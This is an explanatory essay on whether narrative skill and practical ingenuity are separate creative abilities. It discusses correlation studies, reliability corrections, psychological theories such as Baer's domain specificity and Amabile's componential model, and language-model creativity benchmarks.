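# Storytelling and practical ingenuity: one creative ability or two?

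## What the question means and what would answer it

Creativity means producing something new that suits its purpose. People call both novelists and inventors creative, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether the two draw on one ability or separate ones. Researchers now ask the same about language models, programs trained on text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Much of the research involves giving people or models a task and judging what they produce. The tasks can be as different as writing a story and opening a jammed drawer.

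The story task supplies a one-sentence plot, "A woman experiences a disorienting night in a maternity ward", and asks for at least 2,000 words in the style of *The New Yorker*. In *CreativityPrism* (2025), Hou, Zhang and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to 17 language models. The format comes from *Art or Artifice?* (2023), in which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues summarized twelve stories from the magazine in one sentence each and had experts judge stories on a list of tests for creative writing. Some of the experts thought the list was incomplete because it had no test for consistency of voice.

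In the drawer problem, a drawer in a metal desk has slipped out of line and will hardly open. The solver has twelve household objects, including a keyring, a paint roller, an ice cube tray and some pyjamas, and must realign and open the drawer in as few steps as possible without harming its contents. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) includes the problem as an example from its collection of 78 creativity datasets for testing language models. It comes from *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), for which the researchers generated 1,683 such problems with a language model and had people check them. The researchers started with a simple problem, added a property, such as an object's material or size, that ruled out an earlier solution, and then added useless objects. Most of the solvable problems (82%) require using an object for a purpose it wasn't made for,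 such as using a wine bottle as a rolling pin. People find this hard because of functional fixedness, the tendency to see a familiar tool only in its usual role. About a fifth of the problems have no solution, and the right answer is to say so.

The maternity-ward plot requires narrative skill, the ability to make stories that readers or listeners judge original and well made. The drawer requires practical ingenuity, the ability to find new solutions that work for concrete problems, either with the means at hand or by invention. Fiction, engineering, poetry and science are all domains, or fields of creative work. Researchers divide domains differently, with Hou and colleagues sorting their tasks into three and Beaty and colleagues using six.

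Psychologists define creativity as novelty plus value, which they call "the standard definition", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023). Value is required because, in Kant's phrase, "there can be original nonsense". Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, proposes three criteria modelled on patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, observe that the two-part definition is widely accepted but hard to turn into a score. If a scorer adds points for originality to points for effectiveness, a bizarre suggestion that fails to open a stuck drawer can score the same as a sound one. Effectiveness is also judged differently in the two tasks, since anyone can check whether the drawer opens, but a story's success depends on its readers.

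Some philosophers add that a creative thing must come from an agent, which would affect whether a program can be creative. Psychologists generally leave that condition out of their definitions, so researchers can judge a model's story and a person's story by the same standard.

### How researchers score creative work

The most direct method, which psychologists call the consensual assessment technique, is to have people who know the field rate finished work. In *Could Steven Spielberg Manage the Yankees?*, Kaufman and Baer (2002) explain that the raters work independently, see the products in random order and compare them with one another instead of with an absolute ideal. Baer, in *The Trouble with “Creativity”*, likens the technique to how experts choose the winners of the Nobel and Booker Prizes. It suits comparisons between domains because raters judge a single story or collage without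 assuming anything about what else its maker could do.

Tests of divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question, are quicker. In the best-known test, people list uses for an everyday object. Jauk, Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *The Road to Creative Achievement*, gave 297 adults two minutes per object to list uses for a can, a knife and a hairdryer, among other prompts. They counted the ideas and had four raters score the three that each person thought best. Psychologists often read such scores as a measure of general creative potential. Baer objects that this reading assumes a general potential exists, which is the point in dispute.

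Researchers compare performance on two tasks with a correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people or models. At 0, the quality of someone's stories doesn't help predict how well they will do with the drawer, while at 1 it predicts their score exactly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation and 0.6 for 36%.

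When many scores all correlate, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, can account for much of their shared variation. Intelligence tests yield one, known as g, because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. Kaufman and Baer ask whether creative work has a similar factor, c, that explains differences g does not. Intelligence alone may help a person with both storytelling and practical problems, so the two scores could correlate without any shared ability specific to creativity. Baer came to doubt that c exists in people, while Beaty and colleagues report one strong factor across 83 language models.

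### Four meanings of "separate"

Someone who calls the two abilities separate may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The most common claim is that people's scores for storytelling and practical ingenuity barely correlate. To test it, researchers have the same people do both kinds of work, have the results rated and calculate the correlation. A low correlation has several possible explanations. Stevenson, Baas and van der Maas (2021), in *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability*, point out that creativity tests often give unstable results when people retake them, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should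 expect to see only 0.3. Expertise can also lower the correlation, because a practised writer who has never used tools will do better at storytelling than at practical work, whatever talents they started with.

The answer also depends on the kind of score used. According to *General and Domain-Specific Contributions to Creative Ideation and Creative Performance*, the evidence for a general ability comes largely from measures such as activity checklists, which correlate across fields, while the evidence against it comes from low correlations between actual products by the same person. A checklist mostly records how much people do, so somebody who has free time and likes making things may tick many boxes without doing any of it well.

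Another claim is that different traits predict success in each domain. Researchers test it by measuring people's personality and abilities and then seeing, preferably years later, who writes and who invents. Such results need careful reading, because two outcomes can have different predictors and still go together. Jauk and colleagues found this pattern, although they compared everyday creative activity with recognised achievement, not one domain with another. Openness to experience and the number and originality of people's ideas predicted activity. Intelligence predicted achievement but not activity, yet activity also predicted achievement.

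"Separate" can also mean that a person may lose one ability, or never develop it, and keep the other. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. They prefer a double dissociation, which shows the pattern in both directions, because a one-way pattern may mean only that one task was harder. For example, *Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits* reports 28 participants who had dyslexia with normal attention and 27 who had attention deficits with normal reading, which is strong evidence that neither problem underlies the other. For storytelling and practical ingenuity, a double dissociation would require one patient who still tells good stories after a brain injury but can no longer improvise a repair, and another with the reverse pattern.

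A double dissociation would show that either ability can be impaired while the other is spared, but it would leave open whether each has its own mechanism. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* discusses the objection that inferring separate mechanisms this way presupposes a mind made of self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) cites work in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks without such modules. With language models, researchers can deliberately alter a model and see which ability suffers, instead of waiting for injuries.

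The remaining claim is that training in one ability does not improve the other. Psychologists call it transfer when practising one task improves performance on another. A good test randomly assigns people to training in one kind of work, then has raters judge both kinds without knowing who was trained. A null result is weak evidence about correlation, because two skills can correlate well across people with hardly any transfer between them. For example, a good ear helps with both piano and trumpet, but practising the piano does not train a trumpeter's lips.

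### Capacity, disposition and achievement

Each of these claims can concern what people can do, what they tend to do, or what they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument, from the philosophers Berys Gaut and James Grant among others, that being creative takes more than ability. Someone who could do creative things but never does, despite many chances, is hardly creative. On this view creativity is a disposition that includes the motivation to use the ability. The disposition need not last. Arthur Rimbaud was a creative poet in his youth, even though he gave up poetry at 21.

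Language models raise the same difficulty. When Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", the models' creativity scores rose sharply. A model can therefore write much less creatively by default than it is able to.

Achievement also involves other things, such as years of training and public recognition. Jauk and colleagues scored it in eight domains, including literature and science and engineering, on a scale from never having engaged in the field to having sold work in it. Divergent thinking scores and everyday activity followed a bell curve, but achievement scores were heavily skewed, with most people near the bottom and a few far ahead. Potential is also only weakly linked to achievement. Stevenson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.22 between divergent thinking and creative achievement, which means divergent thinking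 accounts for about 5% of the variation in achievement. A list of people who have published novels or registered patents is therefore a poor guide to who could have done so.

### Separate does not mean incompatible

Two entirely distinct abilities can still occur in the same person, just as someone can be tall and have a good memory. If being good at either narrative skill or practical ingenuity means being in the top tenth, and the two abilities are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of people are good at both. For other correlations, if both abilities are normally distributed, the share can be calculated from the two-variable version of the bell curve (the bivariate normal distribution).

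| Correlation between the abilities | Top tenth on both | Top hundredth on both |
|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 3.9% | 0.19% |

If the two abilities were independent, 10,000 people in a city of a million adults would be in the top tenth on both. With a mild trade-off, a correlation of -0.2, there would still be nearly 5,000. To show that no one can be strong in both, a researcher would need to find a correlation close to -1 or a mechanism by which strength in one prevents strength in the other. A correlation near zero is not evidence of either.

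The right-hand column shows why double talent looks rarer than it is. At a correlation of 0.6, about 39% of the top tenth of storytellers are also in the top tenth for ingenuity, but only about 19% of the top hundredth of storytellers are also in the top hundredth for ingenuity. Gregory Lewis explains in *Why the tails come apart* (2015) that few people score extremely high on one measure, and in so small a group the other things that affect the second measure will usually be ordinary. The larger group just below them has more chances to include someone with very good scores on both.

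Gignac (2025), in *The number of exceptional people*, ran a similar calculation as a simulation, using intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. According to the news site ZME Science, about 85 people per million scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on all three, or in roughly the top 2% on each. If the traits had been independent, the figure would have been about 12 per million, so the positive correlations made the combination about seven times as common, though still very rare.

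Time is another reason few people become eminent in two domains. Kaufman and Baer note that it takes about ten years of work before someone can contribute to a field, and few people have a second decade to spend on an unrelated one. They conclude that this scarcity is weak evidence about whether the same abilities could have served in both.

### Stand-ins for practical ingenuity

Researchers seldom ask people to solve a real practical problem, such as freeing a stuck drawer. Storytelling is easy to test, since anyone can write a page and a panel can read it, but practical problems need materials, space and someone to check that the repair holds. Most studies therefore measure practical ingenuity indirectly, through achievement in science, mathematical puzzles, patents, or lists of uses for objects.

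Each of these measures leaves something out. A mathematical puzzle involves no materials and usually has a known answer. Patents reflect employers, money and legal advice as well as inventiveness. Lists of uses are closest in content to the drawer problem, but Hou and colleagues remark that the test overlooks whether the uses are practical, so a person can score well with ideas that wouldn't work. Their own alternative, a "logical reasoning" domain, consists of coding and mathematics. Even the drawer problem is an indirect test, because Tian and colleagues had people read each proposed solution and judge whether it was "feasible and efficient", and nobody tried the solutions out.

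The result can depend on which measure stands in for practical ingenuity. Kaufman and Baer asked 117 college students to rate their own creativity in nine areas and looked for areas whose ratings went together. Solving personal problems fell into a group with writing, communication and relationships, while mathematics and science formed a separate group. These are self-ratings, and personal problems can include quarrels as well as broken hinges. Still, a researcher who used "solving problems" to measure ingenuity would have found it grouped with writing in these data, and one who used mathematics would have found it in a different group. A low correlation between storytelling and mathematics is evidence about practical ingenuity only to the extent that mathematics and practical ingenuity draw on the same ability, which would have to be shown separately.

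## Theories of one creative ability, many, or a mixture

Suppose someone who has written an excellent story about the maternity ward now tries to open the jammed drawer. If one ability lies behind all creative work, this person should do better than most. If each kind of work needs its own skills, the quality of the story doesn't help predict how well they will do. In *Why Grand Theories of Creativity Distort, Distract, and Disappoint*, Baer (2011) borrows another test from the psychologist Zorana Ivcevic. If creativity is one general ability, creative people in every field should share the same psychological traits, whereas if it consists of separate abilities, those traits should differ from field to field. Many theories fall between these two positions, and some that sound general predict very little about how the storyteller will do with the drawer.

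### One ability

Psychologists often date modern creativity research to 1950, when J. P. Guilford gave his presidential address to the American Psychological Association on creativity. He later divided the intellect into 150 separate abilities. Sixteen of them made up divergent thinking, under four headings: fluency (many ideas), flexibility (varied ideas), originality (unusual ideas) and elaboration (working an idea out in detail). At the drawer, a fluent solver thinks of many uses for the twelve objects, and a flexible one thinks of different kinds of use, such as lifting, wedging and pulling. Originality means finding the use that most people miss, and elaboration means turning it into steps someone could follow. A writer deciding what might happen on the ward can also use all four.

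Guilford's own theory doesn't predict that the storyteller will succeed with the drawer, since a person could be fluent with words and with little else. *The Case for Domain Specificity of Creativity* (Baer, 1998) quotes an account of how researchers later replaced Guilford's many factors with one, the ease of producing ideas, and treated it as a sort of g, or general factor, for creativity. The Torrance Tests, the most widely used creativity tests, grew out of Guilford's four headings. They have a verbal and a figural form, and their publishers offer either one as a measure of creativity in general. On the single-factor theory, the storyteller should have an advantage with the drawer.

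In 1962 Sarnoff Mednick proposed a different mechanism, in which creative ideas come from joining things that are only distantly connected in memory. The word "table" makes nearly everyone think of "chair". In some people that association is so strong that little else comes to mind, while in others it is weaker and less obvious associations can surface. Mednick's Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The same mechanism would account for functional fixedness, because someone who associates a paint roller only with painting will not think of it when working on a drawer. A storyteller with a wide spread of associations should therefore do well at such problems, but only when they involve things the storyteller knows about. Mednick remarked that an architect who has never heard of a new material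 can hardly use it creatively.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, treated creative thinking as a kind of problem solving and described problem solving as search. The solver starts from a situation and looks for a sequence of available moves that leads to a situation that passes some test. There are too many sequences to try them all, so the solver relies on rules of thumb. One is to compare the situation with the goal, pick out an important difference and look for a move that reduces it. If one side of the drawer has dropped, the solver looks for something that lifts. A writer also searches through possible events and sentences, but has a much vaguer test for when to stop.

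This theory is general in that one description fits both tasks, but a person who is good at one may not be good at the other, because the useful moves and rules of thumb may be entirely different. Baer makes a similar point about Dean Simonton's theory, in which creators produce ideas more or less blindly and then select among them. Baer calls this a meta-theory, meaning one that suggests what to look for in each domain, and thinks the degree of blindness may vary considerably between domains. *Simplifying Theories of Creativity and Revisiting the Criterion Problem* (2009), a commentary on another of Simonton's models, offers a simple theory based on a capacity that everyone shares. Such a capacity could exist and still not help anyone predict how the storyteller will do, because sharing it doesn't explain why some people do better than others.

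### Many abilities under one name

Howard Gardner argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several intelligences instead of one. The list later grew to eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, naturalist, interpersonal (dealing with others) and intrapersonal (dealing with oneself). Kaufman, Cole and Baer (2009) remark in *The Construct of Creativity* that the list works equally well as a list of areas of creative achievement. Telling a story would rely mainly on linguistic and interpersonal intelligence, and a practical problem like the drawer on spatial and bodily intelligence, so a storyteller's talents would be of little use with the drawer. Gardner's critics have a strong objection, however. In 1996 a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that the test evidence pointed to a general factor, g, which is hard to reconcile with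 separate intelligences.

Baer came to the question through Gardner's book. He recalls that he was then teaching Creative Problem Solving, a method that originated with Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming. Its teachers offer it for tough problems of any kind. If creativity was divided in the way Gardner thought intelligence was, one method could hardly work for all of them. To show that creativity was not divided, Baer had people make several kinds of thing, but the correlations were low and he changed his mind. He ended up accepting a general factor for intelligence, which Gardner's theory opposes, but rejecting one for creativity.

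Baer's theory is that "creativity" is a name for a collection of products. *The Crisis in Creativity Research Stems From Too Little Fragmentation* (Baer, 2014) compares creativity with expertise. Nobody expects an expert on Japanese art to understand aeroplane mechanics, and there is no test of general expertise comparable to the IQ test. The word "expertise" is still useful, but it covers many unrelated bodies of knowledge. Baer also borrows Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another in various ways but have no single feature common to all of them. *There's No Such Thing as Creativity* (Baer, 2022) states the philosophical version of the theory, that creativity is a useful category with no essence of its own.

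Baer claims that the word "creative" may cover things with little in common beyond being new and suitable, and that people use different skills to make them. The second claim needs separate evidence, because the same skill can produce very different things. A carpenter's chairs, staircases and boats don't look much alike, but much the same training goes into all of them.

If Baer is right about people, those who tell good stories are no more or less likely than others to succeed with the drawer. His theory therefore allows for people who are good at both, and he calls citing them as evidence against it a "complete red herring".

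### The 1998 debate

In 1998 the *Creativity Research Journal* published a debate between Baer and the psychologist Jonathan Plucker. Baer argued that creative performance is specific to domains, relying on low correlations between the ratings of different products made by the same people. He also had to explain why questionnaires about people's creative activities give higher correlations, which had been taken as evidence that creativity is general.

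He starts with a questionnaire item on how often the person has won an award for an achievement in literature, where "award" is left undefined. Someone who counts a school certificate will probably count certificates in science and music too, and someone who counts only major prizes will have few awards in any field. The answers then correlate across fields because each person applies the same standard throughout, even if nobody's talents carry over. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the correlations, but it doesn't show that they would be zero if everyone used the same standard.

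Plucker (1998), in *Beware of Simple Conclusions*, replied that most of the work on specificity suffers from "conceptual, methodological, or logical oversights" and that the debate was far from settled. He suggested that products and checklists might give conflicting results because of the methods themselves. According to Baer, he also suggested that having experts rate products assumes specificity. Baer answers that ratings from different domains could have correlated strongly, and that Teresa Amabile, who introduced the technique, expected them to. Baer seems right, but the technique can still lead researchers to underestimate a general ability, because a single poem is a small sample of a person's work and reflects how much poetry they have read and written.

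Baer ended by advising teachers who are unsure whether creativity is general or specific to use exercises from many fields. They lose nothing by doing so if it is general, whereas using exercises from only one field wastes much of the effort if it is specific. This is sensible advice for planning lessons, but it gives no reason to think that creativity is specific.

### Similar from the outside

Psychologists use the term divergent thinking for producing many ideas, whether a person is making a collage or telling a story. Baer objects that the two may look "similar from the outside" and yet be different cognitive processes. Baer later illustrated this with the advice to keep your eye on the ball, which coaches give in both golf and tennis. In golf, where the ball sits still, the advice is mostly about not moving one's head, while a tennis player has to follow a fast, spinning ball while running.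 Learning to do the first therefore helps very little with the second.

Baer applies the same reasoning to personality. A person may be willing to take risks in word play but not in sword fighting. Being "open to experience" or "motivated" could be many separate tendencies that psychologists have combined.

All this shows that a shared name doesn't prove a shared skill, but it doesn't show that the skills are different. Baer can say exactly how golf and tennis differ, but he gives no comparable description of what differs in the mind between inventing a plot and inventing a use for a paint roller. He relies on experiments in which training with one kind of content failed to improve another kind of work. The sporting example also doesn't rule out a general ability, and Baer allows in a footnote that some general coordination may help in many sports. One talent could help with two skills that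 don't train each other, as with the piano and the trumpet, and storytelling and freeing the drawer could be such a pair.

Defenders of a general ability can add that differences in people's knowledge may make it hard to detect. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a general ability accounts for 10% of the differences between people in storytelling and 10% of those in practical ingenuity, and that everything else, such as knowledge and practice, is unrelated between the two. The abilities will then correlate at 0.1. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between the scores falls to 0.05. Researchers would need more than 3,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and Baer's first study of eighth-graders had 50. Such research could easily miss a weak general ability, but it should detect a strong one.

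This defence becomes too easy if its supporters can blame every low correlation on differences in knowledge. Baer makes a similar complaint about the rule that each field takes ten years to master. He argues that a strong general ability should produce many more people who excel in several fields than we see, and that the rule excuses the theory from explaining why there are so few. (He and Kaufman had themselves used the rule to argue that the shortage of such people proves little.) The defence can be tested if its supporters accept that the correlation should be higher among people with equal knowledge. Researchers could use tasks that need little training, such as telling a story aloud and freeing a stuck drawer with household objects, or compare people who know similar amounts about both kinds of task. A higher correlation would suggest that differences in knowledge had obscured a shared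 influence, but that influence might only be intelligence, which Baer accepts as a general influence on creative work.

### Mixed models

Amabile's theory includes general and specific influences, in three components. Domain-relevant skills are the knowledge and technique of a particular field. Creativity-relevant skills are ways of thinking that apply in every field, including divergent thinking and a flexible cognitive style. Task motivation is the desire to do a particular task, and Amabile finds that people are more creative when that desire comes from interest in the work itself.

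At the drawer, motivation determines whether the storyteller gets interested and keeps going. Knowledge of materials and mechanisms provides possible moves and a way to judge which of them would work. The general skills affect how the storyteller explores the possibilities, for instance by dropping an approach that has failed. The storyteller already has the general skills, may or may not be motivated, and could know almost nothing about materials and mechanisms. The theory therefore predicts a modest positive correlation between the two abilities. Conti, Coon and Amabile explicitly predicted this in 1996, in reply to Baer, and found only small correlations between writing and art, none of them statistically significant.

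Kaufman and Baer point out that motivation, or interest in the work, appears to help in every domain where researchers have examined it, yet Amabile considers it the most specific component of the theory. Someone can be eager to write mathematical equations and have no wish to write a sonnet. Interest in one kind of work doesn't carry over to another, so the storyteller's interest in stories gives no advantage with the drawer.

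Kaufman and Baer's amusement park model has four levels. Kaufman, Cole and Baer explain the name by describing a visitor who needs a ticket to get in, then chooses a park, a section of the park and finally a ride.

1. The ticket stands for initial requirements, which are intelligence, motivation and a suitable environment. Creative work of any kind needs some of each.
2. The parks are general thematic areas, such as art or science. Taylor, McKay and Kaufman (2017), in *Creativity and personality*, suggest that the arts may call for more emotional intelligence than the sciences do.
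3. The sections are domains within an area. Visual art and music are both arts, but only visual art depends on the composition of form.
4. The rides are microdomains, or particular kinds of task. An oil painter usually has to know how to mix paints, and a sculptor in metal does not.

In the amusement park model, writing short stories has most of its requirements in common with writing plays, but probably shares only the initial requirements, such as intelligence, with fixing jammed drawers. If these requirements are minimums, and exceeding them doesn't help, the model predicts that they produce no correlation between storytelling and practical ingenuity among people who all meet them, even though they apply to all creative work. If more intelligence always helps, there should be a small positive correlation.

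The model has no set number of thematic areas, so Kaufman, Cole and Baer tried to find out how many there are by asking 3,553 people, mostly students, to rate their own creativity in 56 domains. The answers fitted a structure with seven areas and one general factor above them. Writing fiction belonged to the artistic-verbal area, while mechanical work, logic, computers and law belonged to the problem-solving area. The general factor had a loading (a correlation with the area) of 0.41 for the artistic-verbal area and only 0.15 for problem solving. In this structure, two areas are related only through the general factor, so the expected correlation between them is 0.41 × 0.15, or about 0.06.

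That is close to Baer's position, but it is based on people's beliefs about themselves. Kaufman, Cole and Baer suspect that the average person doesn't think of mathematics or problem solving as creative at all, which would lower the figure regardless of people's actual abilities. The areas also split up practical ingenuity. Work in wood and metal was grouped with painting and crafts, and solving personal problems was grouped with dealing with other people.

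The amusement park model also allows one person to be creative in several areas. Kaufman, Beghetto and colleagues argue in *Creativity polymathy* (2010) that how often this happens depends on the level of achievement. Very few people have matched Benjamin Franklin, who invented bifocals and wrote an autobiography that students still read. At the everyday level, they think most creative people are probably creative in more than one domain. For example, a parent might make up bedtime stories and repair toys in unexpected ways.

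### Stories and practical action

Unlike these theories, Jerome Bruner's is specifically about storytelling. In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986), Bruner distinguished two modes of thought. The narrative mode deals with people's intentions, their actions and the consequences, and a good story convinces by being lifelike. The logical mode, which Bruner called paradigmatic, deals with categories, general causes and proof, and a good argument convinces by being true. Bruner held that neither mode could be reduced to the other, so skill with stories does not indicate skill with arguments.

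Bruner's division applies less clearly to the stuck drawer. Someone who wants it open, meets an obstacle and tries one thing after another is acting like a character in a story, while working out why the drawer sticks is closer to the logical mode. Practical ingenuity seems to need both, so the division gives a better reason to expect a gap between storytelling and mathematics than between storytelling and repairs.

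David Cropley, an engineer, and Arthur Cropley, a psychologist, start from the product. They use the term functional creativity for new things that have a job to do, such as bridges and machines. They rank effectiveness first, then novelty, followed by elegance and whether the solution can be applied to other problems. An original bridge that falls down has failed. A storyteller working on a practical problem may, out of habit, judge ideas by how interesting they are, but one person can learn both sets of standards. The Cropleys' theory therefore explains why stories and repairs should be judged differently, but it does not show that they require separate creative abilities.

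Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, makes the boldest claim for a connection between storytelling and practical ingenuity. In *Storythinking* (2023), Fletcher argues that narrative is primarily a way of thinking about action, and is much older than language. To invent a story, a person imagines someone doing something, works out what it would lead to, and asks what that person or someone else would do next. Fletcher holds that planning uses the same skill, with oneself as the character, and that the skill is especially useful in new situations, where there is too little information to calculate the best choice. On this theory, good storytellers should also be good at solving practical problems, and practice in inventing stories should improve practical planning, which Fletcher has tried to show with training studies.

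The two tasks do overlap as Fletcher describes. Freeing the drawer and plotting a story both take a sequence of actions, each of which changes what can be done next. But the consequences in a story only have to convince a reader. Few readers will object if a character opens a stuck drawer with a keyring, even though this might not work on a real one. Inventing the sequence may well be a skill the two tasks share, but knowing whether it would work takes experience with drawers, as Amabile's theory also implies. A fair test of Fletcher's claim would therefore compare good and poor storytellers who know equally little about furniture.

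Fletcher also claims that computers lack this skill and always will. In *Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature* (2021), he argues that stories depend on reasoning about how one action causes another, but a computer's processor performs only logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. Those operations state timeless relations, as an equation does, and nothing in them corresponds to one event producing another. Fletcher concludes that no program running on such a processor can think in stories, however much text it has processed.

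The last step is weak because a system can do things that none of its parts can do. Computers built from these simple operations, for example, simulate weather by calculating each moment from the one before. Programs have also represented actions and their consequences for decades. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, stored each action with the conditions it needed and the changes it would make, then searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. A few years later, James Meehan's program TALE-SPIN used this kind of planning to produce simple stories, by giving its characters goals and reporting what happened when they tried to reach them.

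Fletcher could reply that these programs only rearrange actions that a programmer has described for them. That is a fair criticism of STRIPS and TALE-SPIN, but it doesn't rest on the nature of logical operations, and it applies less well to language models, which write coherent stories and carry out long plans without being given such descriptions. TALE-SPIN also supports one half of Fletcher's theory, because it turned a planner into a storyteller, as one would expect if the two skills are closely related. But it did so on a computer, which counts against the other half.

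## The same people given several creative tasks

A direct way to test these theories is to give the same people several creative tasks and see whether the ratings of their work correlate. Judges' ratings are better evidence here than people's opinions of themselves. Julmi and Scherm (2016), in *Measuring the Domain-Specificity of Creativity*, describe a study in which 78 fourth-graders rated their own creativity in mathematics, science, writing and art, and experts rated it too. The researchers found no positive relationship between the children's ratings and the experts' ratings in any of the four areas.

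### Poems, stories and equations

In Baer's 1991 study, 50 eighth-graders each wrote a poem, a story, a mathematical word problem and an equation meant to be interesting. Experts rated the creativity of each piece. Two tasks were nominally verbal and two mathematical, but Baer deliberately made the tasks within each pair quite different. The table gives his correlations before and after controlling for academic ability, as measured by standardized tests.

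| Pair of tasks | Correlation | Academic ability held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Poem and word problem | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Poem and story | 0.23 | -0.01 |
| Story and word problem | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Story and equation | -0.03 | 0.07 |
| Poem and equation | -0.14 | -0.14 |
| Word problem and equation | -0.20 | -0.45 |
| Mean | 0.06 | -0.05 |

The two mathematical tasks had the lowest correlation of any pair, and poems correlated slightly more with word problems than with stories, so the pairs do not divide neatly into verbal and mathematical work. Poems may correlate with word problems because a word problem is partly a piece of writing about people doing things, such as buying apples or catching trains. The equation was the only task that needed no prose, and none of its correlations with the other tasks was above zero.

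These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 pupils. The correlation of 0.20 between stories and word problems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.08 to 0.45. The average of all six correlations is more precise, but it combines pairs of tasks whose true correlations may differ.

The right-hand column estimates what the correlations would be among pupils with the same test scores. For poems and stories the correlation disappears, falling from 0.23 to -0.01. If test scores were equally related to the ratings of both, they must have correlated with each at about 0.5. So academic ability was a general influence on these pupils' writing. The first column is the one to use for whether good storytellers also tend to write good poems, and the second for whether there is a c factor, Kaufman and Baer's name for a shared creative ability over and above intelligence.

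The psychologist Nathan Kogan objected in 1994 that the sample was small and that its members were too alike. All 50 pupils were in the top quarter academically. When everyone in a sample is similar on something that affects both scores, the correlation between the scores shrinks. For instance, taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but the correlation is much weaker among children of the same age.

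Baer responded by testing all 128 eighth graders at a school with a wide range of academic ability. If Kogan was right, the correlation between poems and stories should have risen. Baer found a correlation of 0.19, slightly lower than before. This is a good answer to Kogan for poems and stories, but the replication covered only those two tasks, so it can't show how stories and equations would correlate in a mixed group of pupils.

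The 1991 paper also included second-graders, fourth-graders and adults, and the correlations between different tasks were low in every group. Baer tested the fourth-graders again a year later. The only statistically significant correlations were between their scores on the same task in the two years.

Other researchers found similar results in children. Mark Runco had experts rate three kinds of artwork by pupils in the fourth to sixth grades, and the ratings correlated at 0.18 on average. K. Han also found low correlations between domains in a study of second-graders published in 2003. According to *General and Domain-Specific Contributions to Creative Ideation and Creative Performance*, second-graders' scores on a general test of divergent thinking did not correlate with their work in language, art or mathematics.

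Runco's three tasks were all art, yet they correlated no better than poems and stories did. This makes it hard to use low correlations as evidence of a gap between domains. One reading, Baer's, is that creative skills are narrower than whole domains, so even two kinds of picture need different skills. Another is that a single piece of work measures a child's ability so unreliably that everything correlates at about 0.2, whatever the tasks have in common. We can't choose between these readings from the correlations alone, but estimates of how unreliable the measure is can help.

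### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Since random error pulls correlations towards zero, researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

To apply the correction to the 128 pupils, we need to know how consistently a pupil writes creative stories and poems. For stories, Baer reports a correlation of 0.58 between the ratings of one story written at age nine and another written a year later. If we assume, purely for illustration, that both tasks have this reliability, the corrected correlation is 0.19 / √(0.58 × 0.58) = 0.19 / 0.58, or about 0.33.

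The practical difference is modest. At a correlation of 0.19, about 17% of the top tenth of storytellers would also be in the top tenth of poets, compared with 10% by chance. At 0.33, the share would be about 23%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. Judges usually agree closely about creative work, and Julmi and Scherm put the typical figure for experts between 0.80 and 0.90. Using 0.90 for both tasks would give a corrected correlation of only 0.21. But agreement between judges is the wrong kind of reliability here, because ten judges can all agree that a pupil's story is dull and the same pupil may write a very good one the following week. The figure of 0.58 reflects that variation, but it also reflects real change, since some children improve more than others between nine and ten. It therefore probably understates the reliability of a story and makes the correction too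 large.

The correction doesn't make a small study more precise, either. With this sample size, the observed 0.19 is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.35. Dividing both ends by 0.58 gives a range from 0.03 to 0.61, or from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. Jum Nunnally, author of a measurement textbook that psychologists often cite, warned that the correction could be a way of "fooling oneself" into believing the correlation is better than the one in the data. Baer says he applied it to his own results and the correlations stayed low.

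Baer's better argument compares two correlations. Children's stories at age nine correlated at 0.58 with their stories at age ten, which he notes is not far below the stability of IQ scores at that age (0.60 to 0.80). A nearly worthless measure could not predict a story written a year later that well. Yet pupils' stories correlated at only 0.19 with their poems. The shared variance is 34% in the first case and 4% in the second. The comparison is rough because the correlations come from separate studies of children of different ages, but random error alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

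### Why one product per person is a weak measure

A single story can turn out well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the writer's ability. The title may suggest no ideas, or the writer may spend most of the time on an opening that leads nowhere. Another writer may have relevant experience, such as a night spent on a maternity ward. Across several stories, these accidents tend to cancel out.

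If one story has a reliability of 0.58, the average of k stories has a reliability of k × 0.58 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.58), which is 0.73 for two stories and 0.85 for four. If the true correlation between writing stories and writing poems is 0.33, researchers who collect one story and one poem from each person should expect to observe a correlation of 0.19, or about 0.28 if they collect four of each.

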